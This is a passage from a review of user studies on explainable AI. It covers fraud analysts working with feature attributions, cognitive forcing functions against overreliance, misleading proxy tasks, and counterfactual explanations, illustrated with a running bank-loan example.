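Guo and colleagues conclude that an explanation of this kind can still help, but only if people fall short of the ideal. Suppose a busy officer refuses all 100 applications without looking closely. The table of shares then draws the officer's attention to debts, and the officer notices that 30 applicants have student loans and approves those applicants. If 27 repay and 3 default, the bank earns 54 − 18 = 36 thousand, or 0.36 thousand per application, which is 60 per cent of the possible gain. Guo and colleagues call a gain like this the behavioural value of the explanation, and would measure it with a randomised experiment.

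Knowing the maximum helps interpret a disappointing experiment. If student-loan holders defaulted as often as everyone else, pointing the officer to the debts couldn't have helped, and a failed trial would not be evidence against the table. Guo and colleagues would also ask people to decide without explanations first, to see how much of the available information their decisions already reflect.

They applied this check to two earlier experiments. When people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Most of the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgments reflected, so the check would have predicted the failure. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly without help, highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised accuracy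 by 10 points. But highlighting words at random raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap. The framework can measure that effect, but explaining it requires some psychology.

### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Two experiments with professional fraud analysts come close to what both groups of researchers ask for. An online retailer's model scores each purchase for risk, approves the safest, declines the riskiest and sends the uncertain ones to analysts. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three analysts review 1,300 of these uncertain purchases, half of them fraudulent. For the first 200, the analysts saw only the purchase details. For the next 200, they also saw the model's score. For the remaining 900, they also saw the six features that contributed most to the score, as calculated by LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another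 feature-attribution method.

The analysts were 62 per cent accurate with the purchase details alone, 51 per cent with the score but no explanation, and between 57 and 60 per cent with the score and an explanation. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. The improvement from adding explanations to the score was not statistically significant.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. It used the actual fraud rate of 15 per cent and 500 purchases per condition, and let analysts pass suspicious cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. It also added two kinds of sham explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

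Amarasinghe and colleagues also used a different measure of success in the new experiment, the share of possible revenue that the retailer lost through mistakes. Accuracy can be misleading, because if 15 per cent of purchases are fraudulent, an analyst who approves everything is right 85 per cent of the time and catches no fraud. They set the cost of missing a fraud at three times the value of the purchase, to cover fees, penalties and the further fraud it attracts. They set the cost of blocking an honest customer at 0.8 times the value, because the customer may pay another way but may also stop coming back.

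| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 (%) | Seconds per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 (%) | Seconds per case, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 62.0 | 59.5 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 9.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0 | 44.6 | 82.2 | 51.3 | 8.9 |
| With SHAP | 59.7 | 45.7 | 81.9 | 67.3 | 9.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 43.0 | 80.9 | 65.6 | 10.0 |
| With LIME | 58.6 | 50.3 | 83.2 | 57.7 | 11.6 |
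| With random features | – | – | 82.7 | 56.3 | 9.0 |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2 | 62.2 | 9.7 |

This time the score improved accuracy and saved time. Genuine explanations made no significant difference to accuracy or revenue, and taken together they made the analysts slower. The sham explanations did about as well as the genuine ones. LIME had the highest accuracy in the table but also the largest loss of revenue, so a team that measured only accuracy might have chosen it.

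The analysts nevertheless felt better informed with LIME. They were sure of their decision in 36 per cent of cases, compared with 24 per cent with the score alone. Their decisions were no worse with the sham explanations, although they rated the quality of information much lower and so could tell that something was wrong.

These results don't prove that feature attributions are useless to fraud analysts. Only three people took part, and 500 purchases at a 15 per cent fraud rate contain about 75 frauds, too few to detect a small benefit. Everyone also saw the conditions in nearly the same order, with explanations last, so practice may have affected the times. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts were slower with SHAP than with the random features partly because SHAP was the first explanation they saw, before they had learned to ignore explanations.

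There was still room for improvement. By the same accounting, approving everything would have lost about 13 per cent of possible revenue, assuming frauds and honest purchases were worth the same on average. The analysts lost about 9 or 10 per cent, and perfect decisions would have lost nothing. Guo and colleagues' benchmark is meant to estimate how much of the analysts' loss anyone could have avoided using the purchase details.

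The interviews afterwards gave a better idea of what to build. The analysts wanted to know how the highlighted features compared with their own and the organisation's past decisions, which is close to the social transparency that Liao and Varshney describe. They also suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so they wouldn't have to scan the whole transaction.

Chen and Talwalkar (2023), who both worked on the second fraud experiment, conclude in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* that researchers should design tools for particular tasks, and that these tools need not explain the model. In another project, their group studied how people match conference submissions with suitable reviewers. In a simplified version of the task, highlights from popular XAI methods made participants more confident but their decisions worse. The group then worked with an expert in peer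 review to design a tool that highlighted passages in a submission that resembled the reviewer's own work. Participants did better with this tool than with the model's explanations or with no highlights.

### Users who learn

Psychologists can accept the results of the fraud-detection experiments without giving up their principles. Their scorecard ranks feature attributions just above no explanation, so they would have expected the six coloured bars to help little. The analysts saw no examples of the model's failures and could not change a purchase to see how the score changed. The experiments are therefore evidence against the methods developers use most often, but they did not test the psychologists' alternatives.

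Their main reply to the decision theorists is that real users aren't ideal reasoners. Guo and colleagues agree, and describe several ways users fall short. Some understand the facts only roughly, and an explanation helps them if it is easier to learn from than the facts themselves. Others know the odds but choose badly. They can judge whether to trust the model's output by comparing the features it relied on with those they would have used. People who know nothing about the subject or the model can't make this comparison, so they need to be told how likely the model is to be right.

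Which description fits a given loan officer is a psychological question. The officer's own view may also be mistaken, and comparing it with the model's output could then lead the officer to reject good advice. Hullman asks developers to model how people will use an explanation, which requires knowing something about people.

The formula also treats the payoffs as given. A reader of Hullman's essay imagined a loan officer who learns that the system rejected someone because being trans made their job less secure, and who approves the loan because of this. By the bank's payoffs this may be a worse decision, but the officer has learned something from the explanation that isn't included in those payoffs. Hullman agreed that a full account should cover cases where the decision problem is wrongly specified, but added that researchers in much of the vaguer XAI work can't state clear goals even for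 ordinary decisions.

People may also want to understand a system to help them make future decisions that nobody can list yet. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) observes that whoever gives an explanation usually can't identify the decisions the listener will face, and has to assume some general-purpose problem instead. The refused applicant may be thinking about applying to this bank next year or another bank next month, or about whether to take out a student loan at all.

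The fraud experiments were very unlikely to detect this kind of learning. Each analyst saw each type of explanation for only 100 purchases in the first experiment and roughly 170 in the second, and the explanation was always on the screen. The bank could run a longer test. Some officers would work with explanations for three months and others without them, and then both groups would review the same files without explanations. If the officers who had used explanations caught more of the formula's mistakes, they would have learned something that lasted. The bank could also use Guo and colleagues' formula to put a value on those later decisions, if it chose in advance which ones to count.

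## Do people decide better when they must think for themselves?

The bank's longer test would show whether officers still catch the formula's mistakes once the explanations are gone. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports a short test of this kind. People made decisions about food with an AI system's help, then made similar decisions without it. Hoffman and colleagues rely on the study for their principle that people do not necessarily engage with explanations. The study is also relevant to their golden rule, because people who work things out for themselves should learn more.

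### Learning from explanations

Participants looked at pairs of meals and chose the one with more fat, carbohydrate, protein or fibre. Each question depended on a single fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, and three questions tested each fact. Participants answered the first without help, which measured what they already knew. On the second, an AI system called the Meal Assistant might help. The third, again without help, measured what they had learned. The researchers simulated the assistant and made it always right, although they told participants that it was right "most of the time but not always".

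Each of three experiments compared one form of help with two baselines that involved no AI. In one baseline, participants answered and then learned only whether they were right. In the other, they also read the relevant fact after answering. Participants in each experiment went through all three conditions, with different facts in each. The scores below show how much of the possible improvement on the first question participants achieved on average, so going from 50 to 75 per cent correct would score 0.5.

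| What the assistant showed | Participants | Gain with its help | Gain without help | Later gain after its help | Later gain after "right" or "wrong" only | Later gain after reading the fact as feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| The same, after a first answer | 268 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

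All three forms of help improved people's choices at the time, with small to medium effects. Only the explanation alone also helped people learn more than the simpler baseline did (r = 0.23, where 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one). A replication with new participants gave the same results.

Hoffman and colleagues write that hiding the recommendation led to better decisions and more learning than showing it, with or without an explanation. The experiments don't directly show this, because no participant saw a recommendation without an explanation, and the people who saw only an explanation were in a different experiment from those who saw both. The claim about learning is a reasonable inference, since one design beat the baseline and the other two didn't. The claim about decisions has little support. People who saw only explanations were 0.26 ahead of the simpler baseline, compared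 with 0.17 for those who saw the recommendation and explanation together and 0.28 for those who answered first.

The explanations also differed from those that most XAI methods produce. "Avocados are a significant source of fat" is a fact about food and doesn't describe how the assistant reached its answer. Participants learned about nutrition, and nobody tested whether they could predict what the assistant would say. They also had little to work out, since after reading the sentence they only had to look for the avocado. The equivalent at the bank would be to tell officers that most student-loan holders repay, without advising them to approve or refuse.

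One result seems to conflict with the idea that people learn because they think first. In the second experiment, participants showed no measurable learning when they answered and then saw the assistant's recommendation with the fact. The same people learned a good deal when they answered and then read whether they were right, along with the fact. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may take feedback more seriously than optional advice, may give more weight to human experts, or may accept or reject a recommendation without using the reason for it. The certainty of the feedback may also matter, because people who know they were wrong have a reason to find out why.

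The design has other limits. Each person's score in a condition came from fewer than three questions per stage on average, and the learning had to last only a few minutes. The researchers also inferred engagement from learning rather than measuring it directly.

### Catching the AI's mistakes

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) studied overreliance, which means following an AI's advice even when it is wrong. Studying this requires an assistant that sometimes makes mistakes. The researchers suspected that people rarely check each explanation, because checking takes effort, and instead form a general impression of the system's competence. An explanation may then increase overreliance simply by making the system look competent.

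The researchers took their remedy from medicine, where a cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick judgement, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. They tried three versions. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, sometimes with the AI's confidence level, and the rest had no AI.

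The analysis covered 199 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each of whom tried two designs. For each photograph of a meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. Each choice had about ten options, so guessing would give the right ingredient 10 per cent of the time, and both the right ingredient and the best replacement 1 per cent of the time. The simulated AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions because it did not recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

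| Correct answers (%) | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove, all questions | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Full answer, all questions | 17 | 35 | 33 |
| Full answer, AI wrong | 18 | 3 | 9 |

The AI's mistakes were visible because its explanation, shown next to the photograph, listed the ingredients it had recognised. Even so, people who saw the explanation at once found the right ingredient on only 8 per cent of these questions, while people without an AI found it on 49 per cent. Forcing functions closed about half of this gap (d = 0.66, a medium to large effect). Their effect on the full answer was smaller (d = 0.37).

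Over all the questions, though, forcing functions made no significant difference. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people who saw the explanation at once found the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent for those who had to think first. Thinking first therefore raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 on the rest. The researchers did not test that loss, and rounding makes it imprecise. If the same rates held elsewhere, forcing functions would reduce accuracy once the AI was wrong less often than about one time in five. They could still be worthwhile if the mistakes they prevented were more serious than the ones they added.

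No combination of person and AI matched the AI alone, which identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so a compulsory wait worked about as well as making people commit to an answer.

It isn't clear that these steps made people study the explanations. Answering first reduced overreliance here, but people learned nothing from it in the experiments on learning. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who answer first may reflect more on what they already know and stick to it more often. To find out whether the explanations mattered, researchers would need to combine a forcing function with a recommendation that has no explanation, but every participant in the 2021 experiment who had an AI could also see an explanation.

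### Who benefits and who objects

Both teams used four questions to measure need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People who scored higher on this trait learned more from explanations alone (0.39 compared with 0.26). In the 2021 experiment, when the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of this group's full answers that were correct from 2 to 11 per cent. For the other half of the participants, the share went from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not a significant change.

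Both halves improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient to remove, from 8 to 29 per cent in the first half and from 9 to 26 per cent in the second. The second half spotted the AI's mistake nearly as often but was less likely to then choose the best replacement. Buçinca and colleagues worry that such designs could widen existing gaps between people. That worry seems right for the full decision, but less so for spotting mistakes.

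They write in their summary that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the drawback looks milder in the average ratings. On five-point scales, trust averaged 3.91 when the explanation appeared at once and 3.72 with forcing functions, and the wish to use the system often averaged 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was significant. People found forcing functions more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64), but they found the task no harder.

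The case for a trade-off depends more on correlations, since people who trusted and liked a system more did worse when it was wrong. But trusting people might follow bad advice under any design, so this doesn't show that a design has to be unpopular to work. Ratings fell most clearly among people who enjoy thinking, who had also gained the most. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their preference from 3.75 to 3.44. A fall in trust may be a sensible response to an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time.

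A bank would also care about time. Its officers have four minutes for each file, and a 30-second wait would take up an eighth of that.

### Ratings and simplified tasks that mislead

If the officers' ratings can fall while their decisions improve, the bank shouldn't choose an interface by asking which one they like. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) had already shown how choosing this way could go wrong. Participants looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, right 75 per cent of the time, explained its answers either by showing four plates it had identified as similar or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

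In the first experiment, 183 people did a proxy task, a simplified task used in place of the real one. They knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 received the AI's recommendations and saw both kinds of explanation, one after the other.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
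| Proxy task: people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the tasks. In the real task, they preferred and trusted the lists more, but overlooked more of the AI's mistakes when using them. A developer who relied on those preferences would have chosen the lists, which protected less well against overreliance, and would have found no difference in the proxy task's accuracy scores. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

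They think a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can ignore it. One test the bank might use is to ask people to predict scores. This suits a refused applicant, who needs to know which changes would win approval. But for a loan officer it is a proxy task, and an officer who predicts scores well may still approve the wrong people.

Either kind of explanation also raised accuracy in the real task, from 68 per cent with recommendations alone to 74 per cent. This result is less certain than it looks because only 19 people saw recommendations alone, and because the statistical test treated about 2,000 answers as independent although they came from 84 people.

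The team then asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to think aloud while doing the real task. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made these participants think harder about them. Students may also differ from online workers in other ways, though. Interviewing users after they finish, as Hoffman and colleagues recommend, at least avoids changing how they do the task.

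### Explaining a fault away

The participants so far were mostly laypeople with little at stake. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) found that even many professional data scientists looked no harder. The researchers gave 11 data scientists from one large technology company a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. About half used SHAP to examine it. The others had a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so people can read its workings directly.

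The researchers had planted faults in the data. For instance, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average for the dataset, so the charts showed a sudden jump in predicted income at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump. One who didn't wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed about two and a half of six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

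A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience tested whether the content of the charts mattered. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the input names so that the least influential inputs appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others did, so they hadn't ignored the charts entirely. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions, and they rated the model just as ready for use. Overall, about two thirds of the ratings were favourable. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled.

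Some of these people were explaining the model to themselves. One who saw the rearranged charts described a married, college-educated person with a full-time job and concluded that the predicted high income made sense. Chi's physics students could reason from a correct textbook, but these participants had false charts, which their general knowledge about income helped them turn into a believable story. A designer who follows the golden rule also has to give users a way to discover that a story is wrong.

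The study can't show that the tools made anyone worse at finding faults, because everyone used one, and people in the survey could not explore the data themselves. But people read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's and with less mental effort, which gives some support to researchers who prefer to avoid post-hoc explanations.

### When the diagnosis changes

According to one principle, even a careful user needs an explanation only when something triggers the need. Alam (2020), in *Investigating the Impact of Explanation on Repairing Trust in AI Diagnostic Systems*, began by asking seven physicians how they explain a change of diagnosis. They described preparing patients early for other possibilities, showing them test results later, and going back over the whole case when the first diagnosis failed. These accounts show that experienced explainers vary what they say over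 time, but not whether this helps their patients understand more.

Alam then ran the MediBot experiments. In the second, which involved 113 students, adding either charts or examples to written reasons raised ratings mainly around the change of diagnosis. Written reasons alone did no better than no explanation, even when the treatment stopped working.

The thesis reports significance tests without standard effect sizes, and it analysed each student's ratings from different periods as if they came from different people. The journal version with Mueller corrected this, and the effect of timing became clearer.

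It is less clear that this effect is good for patients. In the third week of the first experiment, the patient was getting worse and MediBot was still recommending a diet for the wrong disease. Students who had read its reasons were more satisfied that week than students who had not. MediBot's diagnosis was the most likely one given the evidence, so it was defensible to keep following the diet, but a dissatisfied patient might have seen a doctor and done better. The students could not reject the advice, and nobody measured whether the explanations would have made them follow it for longer. The experiments support the principle of timing as a way to increase satisfaction, but its effect on decisions is still unknown.

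### Newer tasks and language models

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different decisions may need different kinds of support, and that researchers should measure performance and recovery from errors as well as trust. Its first study shows participants the AI's prediction and explanation in stages, which separates their effects within a single decision, something the nutrition experiments on learning could not do.

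*AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier results as mixed. People often follow wrong advice or reject right advice, and teams of people and AI systems often do worse than the AI alone. But it cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped participants recognise when the AI was wrong, so a better explanation can sometimes help without a forcing function.

Researchers are now asking the same questions about language models. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tests whether people rely more appropriately on an AI system's recommendation when a separate language model gives them a written analysis of it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tests how forcing functions in AI-assisted writing affect trust, overreliance and people's sense of thinking critically.

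In the most successful design from the nutrition experiments, people read a fact, such as one about avocados, and still had to decide for themselves. That design is harder to copy with language models, because their explanations often contain the answer and may be false. The newer work qualifies the earlier findings without overturning them, but it gives no reason to expect equally large effects when the help is a page of fluent prose.

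### Which principles hold up

The warning that people may not engage with explanations has the strongest support. It held for online workers who overlooked a missing ingredient and for data scientists who accepted a jump in income at 38. The advice to test systems on real tasks also has good support, because the proxy task was misleading about what people would prefer and did not reveal a difference in how well they caught mistakes.

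The golden rule has narrower support. People learned when they had to use a true and relevant fact to reach a decision, and this design didn't make their decisions worse. There is no comparable evidence here that people learn how an AI system works by explaining it to themselves, and the survey of data scientists shows how they can convince themselves of something false.

Forcing functions have a different benefit, which is that they reduce overreliance. But they take some time and make a system seem more complex, and people who enjoy thinking trust and like the system less. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest using them only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The bank already knows that the formula often misjudges applicants with student loans, so it could ask its officers to decide on those applicants before seeing the score, and show the score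 immediately for everyone else.

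## Do contrasts and counterfactuals improve understanding?

Of all the principles on the psychologists' lists, machine-learning researchers have most readily adopted the idea that contrasts aid understanding, mostly by using counterfactuals. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 distinct methods for generating them. Part of the appeal is legal. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argued that counterfactuals can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. A company can provide them without revealing its model's internal logic, which few laypeople could follow and the company may want to keep secret.

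### Finding the smallest change

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights until its outputs match the data. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. For a model f, a person's real data x and a desired output y′, they look for new data x′ that solve

min over x′, max over λ of [ λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

The squared term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and d is the distance between the new data and the real data. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. A program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats the search until the output is close enough to the target.

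For the distance, they suggest adding up the changes to all the inputs, after dividing each change by how much that input usually varies:

d(x, x′) = sum over inputs k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

The median absolute deviation (MAD) for income is the median distance between each person's income and the median income. Suppose the MAD is 10 thousand for income, 4 thousand for debts and 2 years for years employed. The refused applicant needs 3 more points.

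| Change that would win approval | Distance |
|---|---|
| Earn 6 thousand more | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Earn 2 thousand more and owe 2 thousand less | 2/10 + 2/4 = 0.70 |
| Owe 3 thousand less | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Work three more years | 3/2 = 1.50 |

The method therefore recommends a higher income. With λ at 0.1, the best compromise is an income of 34, which scores 11. Raising λ to 1 gives an income of 35.8 and a score of 11.9, and raising it to 10 gives 35.98 and 11.99. The score approaches 12 as λ rises but never reaches it, so the bank has to round the recommended income up. Otherwise an applicant could follow the advice exactly and be refused again.

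The advice also depends on how much other people's incomes vary. If those incomes varied half as much, earning 6 thousand more would have a distance of 1.2, and the letter would recommend paying off debts, even though neither the applicant nor the formula had changed.

Adding up the scaled changes favours counterfactuals that alter few inputs. If the bank squared the changes before adding them, the nearest counterfactual would require earning about 3.3 thousand more, owing 1.1 thousand less and working three months longer. Wachter and colleagues prefer the plain sum because a short list of changes is easier to communicate.

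They tried several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam score and their race. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but with an unscaled squared distance the program proposed values such as 0.3 and −1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it proposed a grade average of 8.4, about twice the usual maximum. The distance based on MAD gave usable results. For example, the network would have predicted average first-year grades for one student if their exam score had been 34.

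For two Black students, the counterfactual required a higher exam score and being white. This is useless as advice but valuable to someone contesting a decision, because it shows that the prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves out an attribute doesn't show that the prediction was independent of it. For example, a letter that mentions only income may come from a model that also lowers scores for certain postcodes.

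### The alternatives people imagine

This calculation doesn't depend on how people think about alternatives. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) points to research on how people imagine that an accident could have been avoided. People don't spontaneously change continuous quantities such as time or speed, and they tend to change something other than the main cause. For example, they blame a drunk driver for a crash, but when asked how it might not have happened, they imagine the victim taking another route home. Similarly, a refused applicant may imagine having tried another bank, but the choice of bank is not an input to the formula.

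Counterfactuals also seem to take more mental work. Someone who hears "we refused you because you owe 12 thousand" can think about one situation, while someone who hears "we would have approved you if you had owed 9 thousand" thinks about two, the real one and the imagined one. Eye-tracking supports this, since people look at several pictures when they hear a counterfactual and only one when they hear a causal statement. The second possibility gives people more to reason with, but they don't often volunteer counterfactuals. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which people reflecting on an imagined bad event produced twice as many causal explanations as counterfactuals.

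People may also doubt the conclusion that an explanation is meant to support. Suppose they are told that six units of alcohol put a driver over the limit. Someone who remembers that a full stomach slows absorption may not accept that a particular driver who drank six units was over it. Similarly, an applicant who suspects that the bank also checks something else may doubt that lower debts would be enough. If the bank had no other reason for the refusal, it could reduce this doubt by saying so in the letter.

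### What the methods assume

Few developers checked their methods against findings like these. Keane and colleagues examined 117 papers, including the 100 that proposed methods. Only 36 reported any user study, 25 tested the method they proposed on users, and seven compared methods on users. Most of the rest relied on computed measures, which often share the method's own assumptions. For instance, a method designed to find close counterfactuals will score well on closeness.

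Keane and colleagues found no user study showing which measure of distance matches people's own sense of what is close. A house with 2.312 rooms is very close to a house with two, but no real house has 2.312 rooms. They also compare two counterfactuals for a recording of brain activity, one artificial and one a real recording. The artificial one is about a tenth as far from the original, but it contains a spike that makes it unlike the real data. Some methods produce such unrealistic cases up to 36 per cent of the time, and only 22 per cent of the surveyed methods came with any figures on how often they produce acceptable ones.

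Researchers also agree that a good counterfactual changes few inputs, but not on how few. Keane and colleagues found recommendations ranging from one or two changes to as many as 30. One group at the University of Ulm ran the first experiments to vary the number, and participants rated two or three changes well above a single one. If this applies to loans, the MAD-based distance steers banks towards the kind of counterfactual that people like less. But these were ratings, and people may learn more from a single change even if they prefer three.

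In their survey, Keane and colleagues criticise the lack of evidence more than counterfactuals themselves. They report that most existing user studies found counterfactuals useful, though these explanations often required more effort and did not always outperform other kinds.

### Predicting an app's decisions

Warren and colleagues tested counterfactuals in an experiment with 127 people, using a simulated app that calculated whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five inputs: units drunk, duration of drinking, body weight, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full. Participants predicted the app's result in 40 cases and saw the right answer after each one. With each answer, one group read a counterfactual explanation, another read a causal explanation, and the control group read only a statement of the result. Everyone then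 predicted the results of 40 new cases without feedback.

| | Counterfactual | Causal | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people read about a driver over the limit | 3 units instead of 4 would have been under | Over because of drinking 4 units | Over the limit |
| Correct predictions, both stages (%) | 63.6 | 61.4 | 59.0 |
| Satisfaction (eight items, each rated 1–5) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust (eight items, each rated 1–5) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

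Counterfactuals improved predictions significantly compared with the verdict alone, by a little over half a standard deviation. The preprint gives a much smaller effect size, but that figure doesn't match its own averages. Predictions with causal explanations fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. The advantage of counterfactuals was no larger in the second stage than in the first. Even the best group was wrong more than a third of the time, while guessing would be wrong half the time.

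The ratings followed a different order. People were much more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and trusted the app more, although the two groups predicted about equally well. People who had read no explanation gave ratings between the two, not significantly different from either. In this study, Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale therefore did not distinguish people who read either kind of explanation from those who saw only the app's verdict.

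The comparison also gives counterfactuals some advantage because they provide more information. People who read that 3 units would have been under the limit learn the app's verdict on a second driver, just across the boundary from the first, whereas the causal statement repeats a number already on the screen. People who read counterfactuals may have done better because they saw more examples. If so, the bank could achieve as much by showing applicants pairs of similar people, one approved and one refused. Mueller and colleagues recommend such pairs.

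People also predicted better when researchers directed their attention to inputs with only two values (gender and stomach fullness) rather than to weight, units or duration. They improved between the stages only for those two inputs, whichever explanation they had read. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to understand that a credit score must go from "bad" to "good" than from 3.4 to 4.6. Almost no method of generating counterfactuals accounts for this difference. But an applicant told to move from "high" to "medium" debt still has to find out where the boundary is.

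### Predicting for others and deciding for oneself

Byrne's *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems* describes findings that people's preference for counterfactuals doesn't fully match how accurately they predict. Four experiments at Trinity College Dublin examined this mismatch. Participants read 16 of the alcohol app's verdicts with explanations, rated how helpful each explanation was, and then made predictions about 16 new cases. Other participants saw the same cases relabelled as judgements about whether unfamiliar chemicals were safe to handle. In two of the experiments, the researchers reversed all the app's verdicts and explanations.

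| Task in the new cases | App's verdicts | Participants | Explanation rated more helpful | Explanation that led to more answers matching the app's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the app's verdict | Right | 177 | Counterfactual | No difference |
| Decide whether to drive or handle the chemical | Right | 173 | No significant difference | Counterfactual |
| Predict the app's verdict | Wrong | 184 | No difference | No difference |
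| Decide whether to drive or handle the chemical | Wrong | 186 | No significant difference | No difference |

This time most of the counterfactuals described someone as being under the limit with "fewer" units, without giving a number, so they no longer amounted to an extra example. In the first experiment, they gave no advantage in prediction. That fits the suspicion about extra examples but doesn't confirm it, since Warren and colleagues had found no significant difference between counterfactual and causal explanations either.

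Counterfactuals did help when people decided for themselves, but the effect was small and depended on the app's verdict. When the app had judged it safe to drive, people decided better after reading what would have made driving unsafe. When it had judged driving unsafe, the causal explanation worked better. In both cases, the more useful explanation mentioned the bad outcome.

These results raise doubts about the standard use of counterfactuals, which is to tell refused applicants how they could have succeeded, because the applicants' outcome is already bad and the counterfactual describes the good one. But the participants only had to tell safe cases from unsafe ones, whereas a refused applicant wants to know what to change, and "because you owe 12 thousand" doesn't say how far the debt must fall. The results better support giving counterfactuals to approved applicants, who could learn how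 much more debt would have led to a refusal.

The experiments with reversed verdicts show that people's responses to explanations depend heavily on what they already know. In the driving task, people rated the explanations as less helpful than in the chemical task, and their answers matched the faulty app's only 42 or 43 per cent of the time, because they relied on their own knowledge. People judging chemicals had no such knowledge to rely on. Most loan applicants know more about alcohol than about credit scoring, so they would probably struggle to recognise a counterfactual from a faulty model.

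### What a counterfactual leaves out

The objection that counterfactuals supply no causal model can mean that a single counterfactual doesn't show how the bank's formula works. Hoffman and colleagues answer that a counterfactual gives people a way to start exploring.

The other concerns the world outside the formula, where a change may affect several inputs at once. The calculation changes one input and holds the rest still. Suppose the applicant takes a better job to earn the extra 6 thousand and borrows 4 thousand for a car to get there. The new score is 18 − 16 + 6 = 8, which is lower than before. The applicant wouldn't discover this by trying more figures in the calculator unless they thought to include the car loan.

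Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats inputs as independent, but they argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to laypeople, and that counterfactuals can be useful without them. Someone checking a file for mistakes, for example, can reasonably treat an error in the income figure as unrelated to an error in the debts. They accept that experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment, may need counterfactuals based on a causal model. Their defence is convincing when counterfactuals are used to contest a decision, but less convincing when they are used as advice, because an applicant who acts on that advice is intervening in the world much as a doctor does.

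People may also draw unjustified causal conclusions from counterfactuals. Most AI systems learn correlations, but in two experiments, counterfactual explanations of a system's predictions changed what people believed about causes in the real world. An applicant who learns that they would have been approved with debts of 9 thousand may conclude that the extra debt makes people default, when the formula may penalise debt only because people with unstable jobs tend to borrow more. Exploring the formula further wouldn't correct that belief and might strengthen it.

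### Feeling informed

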